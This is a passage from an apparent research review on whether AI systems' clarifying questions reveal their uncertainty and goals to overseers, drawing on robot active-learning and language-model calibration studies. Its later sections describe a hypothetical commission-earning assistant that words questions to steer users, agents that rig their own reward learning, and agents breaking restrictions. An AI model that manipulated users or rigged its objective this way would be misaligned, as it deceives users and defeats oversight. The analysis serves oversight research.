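Participants found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing of what it had learned, and more focused on particular parts of the task (p < 0.01 for all three). The paper's text gives an F statistic, which measures a difference relative to the noise in the data, of 27.81 for "revealing" and 10.55 for "focused", but its results table swaps the two values. Both differences are significant either way. Participants' ratings of how well the two robots' final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly (p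 = 0.233). With ten people, that doesn't prove that the robots learned equally well, although the simulations also suggest that they did.

The researchers ran a second study, with ten new people, to test whether clearer questions lead to better judgements. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning about the cup, whatever the participant answered. After twelve questions, people who had taught the combined robot recognised that it had learned about the shelf and the position but not the cup. With the informative robot, they were undecided about all three, including the two it had learned.

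In the stacking task, participants could stop after any question and declare the robot ready to work alone. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions, but people teaching the combined robot stopped after about six, and those teaching the informative robot answered all twelve without declaring it ready. One participant kept changing their preferences, so it was unclear when that person's robot was ready.

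For an overseer, stopping late is safer than stopping early, but it wastes time and could lead someone to reject a system that works. The stacking task doesn't show whether clear questions would stop people from approving a robot too early, because this robot learned quickly. The cup task is better evidence on that point, since participants noticed a real gap nobody had told them about.

### What the tests leave open

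The robot in the cup task didn't know which cup to choose, and its belief reflected that uncertainty. A robot that was certain but wrong would be more dangerous. The method might expose this error too, because revealing questions show what the robot would do as well as what it is unsure about. If it were wrongly certain that plates belong in the sink, both options in its question would put them there, and the owner could object. A spoken question such as "How high should I carry the plates?" wouldn't reveal the error. Habibian and colleagues didn't test this case, and their participants could answer only with the first option, the second, or "I don't know", so anyone who noticed the error would have had to correct it outside the procedure.

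The tasks also had only two or three features each, all easy to see and name. Even so, some participants said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on, such as when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. A coding assistant's idea of what a programmer wants can't be reduced to a few such features, and an onlooker wouldn't know which differences between two drafts to consider.

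Finally, the robot was cooperative by design. It planned its movements from the reward function it was learning, so the objective it acted on was the same as its model of the user's objective, and people who understood one understood the other. It also tried to make the onlooker believe the truth, but the same calculation would work with a false summary in place of the true one, z*.

### Why informative questions hide progress

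*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why a robot that seeks only information can seem not to be learning. Such a robot chooses options that it currently scores about equally, because it can't predict how the person will rank them. It also chooses options that are very different from each other, so that the person's answer isn't random.

Suppose the dish robot has correctly learned that its owner wants the plates carried low and put on the stack, and gives these wishes equal weight. To find out whether one matters slightly more, it can ask the owner to choose between "low but off the stack" and "high but on the stack". Each option is wrong in one respect, so neither shows the movement the owner wants. As the robot's estimate improves, options that it scores equally are also scored equally by the owner, so the owner keeps seeing mediocre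 behaviour even when the robot has almost finished learning.

Dennler and colleagues' alternative generates options near those the person has ranked highly so far, then picks a few that are easy to tell apart. Fourteen people used this method and two others to teach one robot to hand over objects and another to make expressive gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how much the robot seemed to adapt to them at 5.18 with the new method and 4.48 with pure information gain, which they also ranked last on average. The new method has no model of an onlooker's beliefs, so part of what Habibian and colleagues achieved may come from showing better behaviour over time. However, the study measured only how much the robot seemed to adapt, and a robot can seem to adapt without the person knowing what it has learned.

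### When people misread the robot

Researchers once hoped that a robot's questions would show what it was learning without being designed to do so. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argued that active learning is "inherently transparent" because each question points to something the learner is unsure about. They tested this in a pilot study with Simon, a humanoid robot that learned concepts made from pairs of coloured paper shapes, such as a "snowman", which was a small circle above a large one.

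Simon chose its questions by committee and asked them with gestures. To request a small red circle in the bottom position, it pointed at the bottom piece, looked towards the small circles and lit its ears red. The researchers told participants that Simon might try to communicate but not what its gestures meant. Five of the seven participants who saw the gestures didn't realise they were questions about particular shapes. One interpretation was that red ears meant the robot was angry. Two other participants taught a version of Simon that didn't make these gestures.

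| Teachers | Number of people | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the gestures | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no such gestures | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the gestures | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

Nine people are too few for firm conclusions, and those who understood the gestures may have been better teachers anyway. But Chao and colleagues offer a plausible reason why misread questions could be worse than none. People who saw no gestures worked through the possible shapes systematically. Those who misread the gestures seemed to assume Simon was keeping track, and 30% of their examples taught it nothing new, compared with 16% for the first group.

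The one person who followed all of Simon's suggestions became "skeptical" when the questions stopped and ran many tests to check what the robot had learned. The caution was sensible, though Simon had learned all four concepts perfectly.

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes a later experiment in which Simon made requests aloud, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Twenty-four people each taught it in four ways: without questions, with a question after every example, with questions only under certain conditions, and with questions only when the teacher invited them. They then estimated how accurately it would recognise new examples. They overestimated its accuracy when it asked no questions. When it did ask, their estimates were closer to the truth but too low, and they kept teaching after Simon had finished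 learning.

Overestimating what the robot has learned is the more dangerous error, because it leads people to stop teaching too soon. When Simon asked nothing, only six of the 24 participants taught the concept exactly. Still, everyone taught without questions first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in their estimates.

Simon's spoken questions didn't always signal uncertainty either. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so if the example it wanted differed in both shapes, it had to make two requests, and the first might produce a pair it could already classify. Some participants noticed this when they tested Simon on the requested pair and found that it could already classify it. They had understood the request correctly, but would have been wrong to infer that Simon was unsure about that pair. An overseer of a language model may face a similar problem if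 an interface permits only multiple-choice questions, or if the model needs an answer to one question before it can ask another.

### Robots that name what they don't know

A robot can spare people much of this inference by saying what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations, in which a person guides its arm through a task. The robot looks for features that the person may have neglected. Suppose someone shows it ten times how to carry a coffee cup, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the cup. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

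For each feature, the robot measures the variance across demonstrations and compares it with two reference distributions from simulations, one for movements that deliberately control the feature and one for movements that ignore it. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model helps exclude features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot might then say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and ask for new demonstrations that take that distance into account.

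Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label, demonstration and feature queries. This robot makes a demonstration query that names a feature. A pure feature query would ask whether the distance to the laptop matters at all, which would separate indifference from neglect more directly. Merker and colleagues suggest adding such a query in future.

One study tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot either simply asked for more demonstrations, first performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it had neglected. Participants who watched the robot perform often misidentified what it hadn't learned. Those who heard the feature named overwhelmingly reported emphasising it in their demonstrations. The learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and worsened by 0.018 and 0.016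 in the other two conditions, on a scale where 1 is the full range of reward among the test movements.

Much of that small improvement came from the robot giving the named feature more weight when it learned from the new demonstrations, which made sense only if the teacher had been told to focus on that feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers supplied the right feature.

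*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a second system, which combines this method with comparison questions. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it seemed to have learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves it uncertain mainly about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it chooses ones about those features. Before asking them, the robot names the feature and asks the person to focus on it.

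Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the revised belief and with or without the explanation. Both changes improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. But participants didn't significantly prefer them, and some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. As in the earlier study, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

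If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it throws away good information and then asks about what it discarded. The question would accurately reflect the robot's new belief, but an observer might conclude that the person had taught that feature badly.

Someone watching the dish robot has to work out what its options imply. If the robot instead says "I am uncertain about the height," the observer has to decide whether to believe it and whether the robot has other doubts it didn't mention. The observer can still check the statement by comparing the two options. If both have the same height, or if they also differ in where the plates end up, the statement doesn't match the question.

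### What the third premise requires

These studies support the third premise of query-based inference, that an observer can carry out the inference, when designers have made the questions readable. Habibian and colleagues' participants could tell what the robot had learned when its questions were chosen to show this, but were undecided otherwise. People teaching the robot Simon mostly misread its gestures, and they underestimated how much it had learned even when it asked questions aloud. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that useful questions will also show what a system has learned.

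Designers could instead keep the questions unchanged and teach observers how the system chooses them. None of the researchers in these robot studies explained the acquisition rule to people and measured whether their inferences improved. The experiment would be easy to run, and for an explicit active learner, teaching the rule might avoid the need to make questions less informative so that they are clearer. Teaching is harder with a language model, because nobody knows its rule. Training could reward clear questions directly, but the reward that Deng and colleagues gave their clarifier did not favour questions that an onlooker could interpret correctly.

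## When questions and stated uncertainty disagree

Nobody wrote an explicit rule for how a language model chooses its questions, so an observer can't look up the belief behind them. To find out whether the questions follow the model's uncertainty, researchers have to measure that uncertainty separately. They have done this with puzzles, trivia questions and office work. The models they tested often stay silent when unsure, ask when they seem sure, ask about the wrong thing, or report one level of confidence and act on another.

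### Three measures of uncertainty

Suppose a travel assistant is deciding whether to buy a refundable ticket. If an overseer asks how likely the user is to need one, the assistant might reply "10%", which is its stated uncertainty. The overseer can also run the same booking ten times. If the assistant buys a refundable ticket in four of the ten runs, its sampled uncertainty is much greater than its stated uncertainty. A third kind of measure comes from inside the language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Researchers can also look for signs of confidence in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute.

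These measures can differ widely for the same decision. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle game in which a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI model which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, and where. Over 554 placements, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. Its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 97%. When the researchers separately asked it for a probability for every piece, it assigned an average of 55% to the piece it had placed. These stated probabilities were far better calibrated, but no better at separating right placements from wrong ones. Given one of each, either measure would rank the right placement higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

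*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in four models. In one of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted each measure better than the other measure did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures partly reflect something richer inside the model. So when a model's questions disagree with its stated uncertainty, the stated uncertainty isn't necessarily the better guide.

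### Unsure but silent

A model can recognise that a request is ambiguous and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from a standard collection, 575 of them ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models almost never sought clarification. The two Claude 3.5 models did so most often, but in no more than about 5% of their answers. The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

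The models may have been worse at recognising ambiguity than the title suggests. Most also called many clear questions ambiguous, and several classified fewer than half of the clear ones correctly. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions even if it can't identify what is wrong with them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking questions. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

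Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, used sampled uncertainty instead. They had six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer each of 1,832 questions from the same collection ten times. Sometimes all ten answers agreed, and sometimes all ten differed. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. Even when the researchers told the models that they could answer, ask or decline, the choice didn't depend on how much the ten answers varied in most of the models. The choice did depend on that variation once the researchers put the ten answers into the prompt.

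In the puzzle game, a wrong guess spoils the pattern, so a model has more reason to ask. Poelitz and colleagues replayed individual turns with three models. When the models saw the board as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, so the newest model didn't ask the most. Nearly all the questions were specific, such as which of two similar pieces the person meant.

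GPT-5 also asked more often on troublesome turns, where the AI player in the original game had chosen the wrong piece. It asked on 22.3% of these turns and on 11.1% of those where the player had chosen correctly. If an observer initially thinks a turn has a 50% chance of being troublesome, a question from GPT-5 should raise that to 67%, but silence should lower it only to 47%. Silence was already hard to interpret when the observer knew the system's rule, and here it provides almost no evidence. When GPT-5 read a description of the board instead of seeing an image, it asked more often overall, but not significantly more often on troublesome turns than on the others.

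### Confident but asking

Other models ask about things they seem sure of. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares and a listener has to pick it out. The descriptions came from earlier games between people, and the models played the listener. Each model first had to pick a grid five times without asking anything, and its confidence was measured as the share of its answers that matched its most common answer. The researchers then repeated the items and told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

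| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Items it asked about | 13% | 24% |
| Accuracy without asking, all items | 91% | 77% |
| Accuracy without asking, items it later asked about | 71% | 78% |
| Confidence, all items | 99% | 91% |
| Confidence, items it later asked about | 96% | 87% |

GPT-5-mini is more likely to be wrong on the items it asks about. The chance that it would have picked the wrong grid is 29% on those items and about 6% on the rest, compared with 9% overall. Its confidence barely differs between the two groups, so confidence alone would hardly have revealed this.

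Qwen-72B asked almost twice as often, but in this sample of about 480 items, it would have been right just as often on the items it asked about as on the others. In the full set of games, it did tend to ask about somewhat harder items, with an accuracy of 63% on those compared with 71% overall. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it picked the right grid only about half the time.

Five runs measure confidence only coarsely. A model that would choose the same grid 90% of the time gives five identical answers in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), so five runs often miss mild doubt. Ali and colleagues therefore also checked Qwen-72B's token probabilities, which showed 84% confidence overall and 77% on the items it asked about. That gap is wider than the one in the table but still small for a model told to ask only when uncertain.

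Some models ask for help even when doing so guarantees a lower score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer by itself or consult an expert, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting it. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert could score at most −0.5, while a model that answered wrongly by itself scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of trials.

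Four of the seven models consulted the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often when doing so carried a 0.1-point penalty than when it carried none. With that penalty, Qwen3-32B consulted the expert on 84% of the questions it was most confident about, as measured by token probabilities. Comparing expected scores would have justified consulting the expert on at most 5% of those questions. The wording may be part of the reason, since the prompt presented the penalty as being for waiting. In a version with no penalty, adding that the expert replies after 0 seconds made five of the seven models ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

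The expert in this experiment isn't the user, and the questions are about facts, not preferences, so the experiment tests clarification only indirectly. It more directly tests the idea that an observer can use the questions a system chooses to ask to infer how reluctant it is to interrupt. That reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that some of these models prefer to lose points.

### Asking about the wrong thing

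A question may reflect real doubt and still mislead an observer about what the model doesn't know. One of the researchers on the coloured-grid study read all 116 questions that Qwen-72B asked and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. In one case, the speaker had said that the middle square was dark purple, and the model asked which grid the speaker meant. Working that out is the aim of the game, so the question doesn't show what confused the model. The same researcher then answered every question helpfully. Qwen-72B's confidence on those items rose from 87% to 90%, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, so either it didn't need the information it had asked for or it couldn't use it.

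Baan and colleagues describe a more misleading error. When a model doesn't know who played a certain character, its ten answers may name several actors. After reading those answers, a model sometimes explained the variation by inventing film adaptations. It could then ask the user which adaptation they had in mind. An overseer would conclude that the model was unsure what the user wanted, when it actually didn't know who played the character.

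Reading its own answers also made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at identifying ambiguous questions. When it had only the instructions, 77% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous. After it read its ten answers, the share fell to 64%, not far above the 59% in the whole collection. The larger and smaller Qwen3 models showed the same decline. Their requests for clarification followed their sampled uncertainty more closely, but much of that uncertainty was unrelated to the user.

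A model can also fail to notice the gap. Poelitz and colleagues gradually changed the instructions in the puzzle game from over-specific to vague. The models' errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of their stated beliefs rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. (Having no idea which of the 24 pieces to choose would be 4.6 bits.) The models also more often held back from placing a piece. In another test, the researchers kept the instructions the same but surrounded the right piece with look-alikes. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy increased only about a fifth as fast as it had with vagueness, and the models held back hardly more than before. A model often switched its first choice to a look-alike and remained about as confident, rather than spreading its belief over the look-alikes, so its questions and its stated uncertainty agreed but were both wrong.

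Poelitz and colleagues also tested what happens when people rely on signals like these. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the game and asked whether they would accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were correct. In two of the five conditions, some of the model's messages included an expression of doubt.

| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
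|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description, and doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description, and doubt where the model's stated belief was most uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Well-targeted doubts helped them about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers could target them well only because they knew the right answers. Doubts based on the model's stated belief fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, so 69% were on wrong placements, when about 64% of all placements were wrong. A doubt on a correct placement cut acceptance from 87% to 49%. Overall, people judged significantly worse with these doubts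 than with the well-targeted ones, and no better than with the description alone.

The messages in this study contained hedges, not questions, and the participants only judged recorded turns. But a question also signals where the model has doubts, so a question about the wrong thing could plausibly mislead an overseer in the same way.

### Reporting one confidence and acting on another

Two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on whether models act on their confidence. Both let a model decline to answer, which resembles asking a question because the model has to decide whether it is sure enough to go ahead.

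Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. If a model's confidence is c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ on average. It should therefore answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers varied the penalty up to 100 points and asked the models how confident they were. The threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 point, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

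The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. With that confidence and a penalty of 10, answering is worth 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points, so it should decline. For penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the formula on only 26% of questions. Using code to apply the formula to the model's stated confidence would have raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models would have scored higher this way. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

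Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions, first without the option to decline and then with it. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Its first-round confidence, based on token probabilities, was a far better predictor of whether it would decline a question than the question's difficulty was. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. In all four models, stated confidence also predicted declining, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

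They also tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They found a pattern in its activations that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma declined 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in the activations drives the decision. However, the researchers had sorted the trials by how strongly Gemma favoured its best answer over declining, so the pattern may partly represent a preference for answering rather than confidence.

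In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to decline if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each team varied. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty from which they had to work out the threshold. Both findings could be true of the same model if it declines more often when it is less sure but doesn't become more cautious when the penalty rises from 1 to 100.

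The prompts differed too. Kumaran and colleagues told the models in the trivia test that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it declined only 4% of the time. When their threshold instructions barely affected Gemma, they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. Their results therefore show that models can act on their confidence under suitable conditions, but not that they usually do. These differences don't fully resolve the conflict, because Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence and saw no change, perhaps because the models needed someone to work out the threshold for them.

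The study of paid help supports this reading, because both patterns appear in a single experiment. All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident. But when the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and its help was free, their use of it changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. If they had compared expected scores, their use would have risen by 42 to 72 points. You et al. also gave the models the same kind of choice as a pure arithmetic problem. The models picked the better action 59% to 69% of the time when working from the accuracies and the price, and 83% to 100% of the time when the prompt supplied both expected scores.

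These seven models had to choose without reasoning first, so a model that reasons step by step might do better. But two of the models that ignored the penalties in Wang and colleagues' test were reasoning models. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, followed the formula on only 12% of questions, the lowest score of the ten.

One of the best ways to interpret a language model's questions is less reliable if the model ignores what it is told about the stakes. In the insurance example, an observer lowered the stakes to find out whether the travel assistant asked about the ticket because a mistake would be serious or because it was unsure. A model that ignored this change would keep asking as before, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it regards a mistake as very serious.

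### What working agents ask about

Product data cover far more questions than any experiment, but the causes of those questions are harder to separate. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, its coding agent, lists the most common reasons the agent stopped work. The last column below is an interpretation of what each kind of stop could reveal.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops | What it could reveal about the agent's model of the user's objective |
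|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Which differences it thinks the user may care about |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Little, since the doubt is about the software |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What it finds unclear in the request |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | Little, since it needs the access whatever the user prefers |
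| To get approval before acting | 11% | Possibly that it thinks the action may be unwelcome |

About a third of Claude Code's stops were requests for test results or access. These reveal little about the agent's aims, because an agent with quite different aims would also need working passwords. An overseer who just counted the questions would therefore overestimate how much they reveal about objectives. The list of reasons for stopping comes from Claude's own classification of the sessions, which Anthropic's staff edited lightly, and it isn't exhaustive.

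The same data hint at questions that Claude Code should have asked but didn't. The most common reason users interrupted it, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases Claude may have been unsure and gone ahead anyway, or it may not have noticed that anything was missing, and the figures don't show which.

Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic cautiously takes as a sign of some calibration. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at a fixed rate per decision, regardless of its doubts, would also ask more often on them.

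In tests, models differ greatly in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three models each did 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information. The models could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which time they may already have acted on a guess.

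The software around a model can matter even more. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing, for a total of 20,160 runs. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Rates varied almost twice as much between harnesses as between models, mainly because of NullClaw. An overseer who compared a model's questions in two products could easily mistake a difference in software for a difference in what the model had learned.

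The agents rarely asked about unclear restrictions on their actions. When the instructions left out a restriction, the agents finished the task about as often as with complete instructions (77%), but they broke the restriction in 95% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents asked would have raised compliance by less than 5 percentage points. They didn't measure uncertainty, and an agent may have had no reason to suspect that a restriction existed. When the instructions mentioned the restriction but left its scope ambiguous, the agents still broke it in more than half of runs.

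### Why the signals come apart

Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible. Models learn to produce whatever earns a high reward, so if people rate direct answers as more helpful than questions, a model learns to answer even when it can tell that the request is ambiguous. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits with developers being able to train the opposite habit, as Anthropic does by training Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

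The help-seeking study has more direct evidence that training can change how a model uses its confidence. You et al. trained three of their models to choose between answering and consulting the expert. On new questions, the points lost through poor choices fell by 59% to 87%, while the models' accuracy and calibration when answering alone hardly changed. Much of the problem therefore lay in how the models used their confidence. But training also made their choices less consistent. When offers for the same question differed in the expert's accuracy and price but were worth the same on average, the trained models were more likely than before to accept one and reject another. To an observer, their requests for help might make more sense on average but be harder to explain with a single rule.

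Prompts also have large effects, as the 20 paraphrases for Gemma and the expert who replies after 0 seconds show. A model this sensitive to wording may ask a question because the prompt mentioned asking, regardless of what it believes about the user.

Even a model that always acted on its stated uncertainty would ask many badly aimed questions, because it often doesn't know where it is likely to be wrong. In the puzzle game, the entropy of a model's stated belief poorly predicted its mistakes. Flagging every placement where the entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones. You et al. found something similar when they let ordinary code, instead of the model, decide whether to use the model's answer or the expert's. Eight models gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question this way, but the code did just as well when it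 knew only each model's average accuracy as when it used the model's stated confidence on every question.

### What this means for the first premise

The first premise of query-based inference is that a system's queries depend on its uncertainty and its aims. These studies weakly support the part about uncertainty. GPT-5-mini asked more about grids it would have got wrong, and all seven models in the help-seeking study consulted the expert more when they were less confident. But the strength of the link varies greatly between models, and wording or software can change how often a model asks questions without changing its knowledge. An overseer therefore needs a baseline for each combination of model and product. One way to get it is to count the system's questions on requests with known gaps and on requests without them. If it asks equally often on both, its questions are not evidence of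 uncertainty.

Most of these results come from superseded models, but newer ones do not clearly behave better. You et al. ran a shorter version of their test on 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the price that guarantees a loss, 28 models clearly consulted the expert more than 5% of the time, and 16 more than half the time. These totals don't show where the two GPT-6 models fall. The AM-Bench results, from models released in 2026, show that current agents still fail to ask about important gaps.

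The studies provide almost no evidence on the premise's claim about aims. Their tasks were ambiguous, incomplete or difficult, but none of the researchers gave a model an aim that conflicted with the user's and then examined its questions. In ordinary trivia tests, models commonly recognise an ambiguity and don't mention it, and a habit of answering is enough to explain this, so silence alone does not show that a model is hiding something. Even perfectly calibrated questions would not show that a model was working for the user, because the travel assistant that secretly earned commission could ask them too.

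## Questions chosen to influence the answer or the observer

The fourth premise of query-based inference is that the system does not choose its questions for the effect they will have. A model that asks about the wrong thing because it is confused still gives an observer genuine evidence of its confusion. If the model chose the question for its effect, the observer can no longer rely on it as evidence of confusion.

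The travel assistant that secretly earns commission on refundable tickets might ask, "Since plans often change, shall I make this refundable?", because most people say yes to that wording. To seem considerate to an overseer, it might ask whether the user is on a tight budget, even though it has no use for the answer. Or it might ask about the budget without trying to impress anyone, because its developers rewarded questions that reviewers liked. The premise fails in all three cases, but an overseer would have to look for the failure in different places.

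### An agent that chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to choose, and the first parent's answer determines whether the child is rewarded for becoming a banker or a doctor. The child can earn 10 if rewarded for banking, but only 1 if rewarded for medicine. A child who wants the most reward, and knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", will ask the mother. The question teaches the child nothing, because they could already predict both answers, but choosing whom to ask lets them pick their own reward function.

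Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. The test is whether the agent's choices change the reward function it should expect to end up with:

Σ P(history | policy) × E(R | history)

A history is a record of everything the agent did and observed, and a policy is its way of choosing actions. E(R | history) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given that history. The learning process is unriggable if the sum of these averages, weighted by how likely each history is under a policy, is the same for every policy. The child gets the banker's reward function by asking the mother and the doctor's by asking the father, so that process is riggable.

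An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the world fixes the correct reward function, and the agent's questions only help it find out what that fact is:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable. The child can learn which of two possible worlds they live in by asking either parent, and can't push the result towards banking by choosing whom to ask, so the incentive to rig the answer disappears.

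An unriggable process can still go wrong if it is influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

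The same conditions apply to the wording of a question. Suppose 10% of users need a refundable ticket. A neutral question gets a "yes" from only those users, while a leading one gets a "yes" from 60% of users, including everyone who needs a refundable ticket. If an assistant treats every "yes" as true, its learning process is riggable, because the assistant can raise the share of users it credits with this need from 10% to 60% just by changing the wording.

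An assistant that treats the answer as evidence about a fact would discount a "yes" to the leading question, putting the chance that the user needs a refundable ticket at only 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. After a "no", it would put the chance at zero. Its estimate would still average 10% across users, so asking the leading question would not raise that average. The assistant would also learn less from it, 0.08 bits instead of 0.47, which gives it a reason to prefer the neutral wording. An overseer could test whether the wording is shaping the assistant's conclusions by assigning the two wordings to users at random and checking whether it concludes that many more people need refundable tickets in one group.

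Armstrong and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an algorithm has a motive to tell a user a secret password while nominally asking for it, because the algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the password correctly.

### What rigging looks like from outside

To see how such agents behave, Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Every step has a small penalty. Before it asks anyone, the agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

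They compared this agent with a second agent, for which the correct career is whatever the mother would say, whether or not anyone asks her. The table shows the first agent's reward by its own count and by the mother's standard, and then what the second agent does.

| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its own count | Mother's standard | What the second agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
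| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once (9.9) |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once (0.9) |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her (5.0) |
| Either answer, but always the same | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same (5.2) |

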